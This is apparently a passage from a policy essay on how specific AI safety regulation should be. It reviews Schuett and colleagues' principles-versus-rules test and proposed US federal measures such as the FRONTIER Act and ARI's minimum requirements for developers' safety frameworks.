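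Schuett and colleagues applied the test to nine safety practices that the UK government listed in 2023. They call the test coarse and are unsure about many of the exact positions.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Abstract | Developers, with regulators overseeing them |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Abstract, even in technical standards | Developers |
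| Reporting on models and incidents | Quite specific | Regulators |
| Security, including model weights | In the middle | Regulators and standards bodies, with national security experts |
| Channels for reporting flaws | Specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI-specific ones | Regulators for software flaws; standards bodies and companies for AI-specific ones |
| Labelling AI-generated material | Rather specific | Standards bodies, with companies' expertise |
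| Research on AI risks | Abstract, except on access for outside researchers | Mainly companies, academics and civil society |
| Preventing misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies set goals; developers choose methods |
| Controls on training data | Quite abstract | Mainly developers |

They therefore advise governments to start mostly with principles, supervise developers closely, build expertise urgently, and move toward rules as good practices emerge. Regulation doesn't always move from principles to rules. American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements and moved toward principles from the 1990s. But those regulators initially knew more than the industry, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

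This advice depends on supervision. Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest, and under their own test, such a conflict requires either specific rules or close oversight. A government that adopts the principles without the supervision leaves developers to interpret their own duties. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

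Since 2024, the United States has made more progress on requiring safety frameworks than on supervision. Schuett and colleagues had expected President Biden's executive order on AI to produce quite specific reporting rules, but the Trump administration departed sharply from the order, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes. States kept legislating in the meantime. But *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that state laws requiring safety frameworks don't guarantee that the frameworks are adequate.

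Congress began to consider the adequacy of companies' safety measures in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. LawAI, a legal research group, says that the draft's transparency duties resemble those in California and New York, but that outside verifiers would also assess how well companies reduce risk. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its own federal blueprint around the same time.

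### Federal minimums and the danger of fixing poor tests

In July 2026, lawmakers introduced a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give a Commerce Department official 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The official would have to review them at least once a year. This is the fifth form in the table above, in which an outside body fills in the content by a set date, but here it would be backed by law.

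Under the bill, the largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is still a standard, because someone would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a thousand deaths. The penalties are clearer than California's in one respect, since each day of a continuing violation would count separately.

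ARI proposes more demanding minimums. A developer would have to explain, for each of five types of risk, how it tests for the danger and why those tests are sufficient. It would also have to define its thresholds by a model's behaviour or test results, and specify when it would notify the government. Complying would not give developers a safe harbour, and the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

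The main objection to detailed minimums is that they could lock in poor tests. Schuett and colleagues warned in 2024 that methods for testing dangerous capabilities were new and changing quickly, and that the best way to draw out a model's abilities can differ between models. A required test might soon become obsolete, and developers would have less reason to invent a better one if the law still made them run the old one.

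Both proposals respond to this problem. Besides the yearly review, the FRONTIER Act would revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete. But AI can change a lot in a year, and a review helps only if somebody has developed a better test. ARI would make developers justify their own tests, which leaves more room for improvement than prescribing one test for everybody.

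ARI wants to ensure that the public's margin of safety never falls below the level set in the previous review. That could be hard to check when the tests change. If a model's safeguards stop 95% of attacks in an old test and 80% in a harder new one, a regulator can't tell from the scores alone whether the public is less safe. It would have to run both tests on the same models before retiring the old one.
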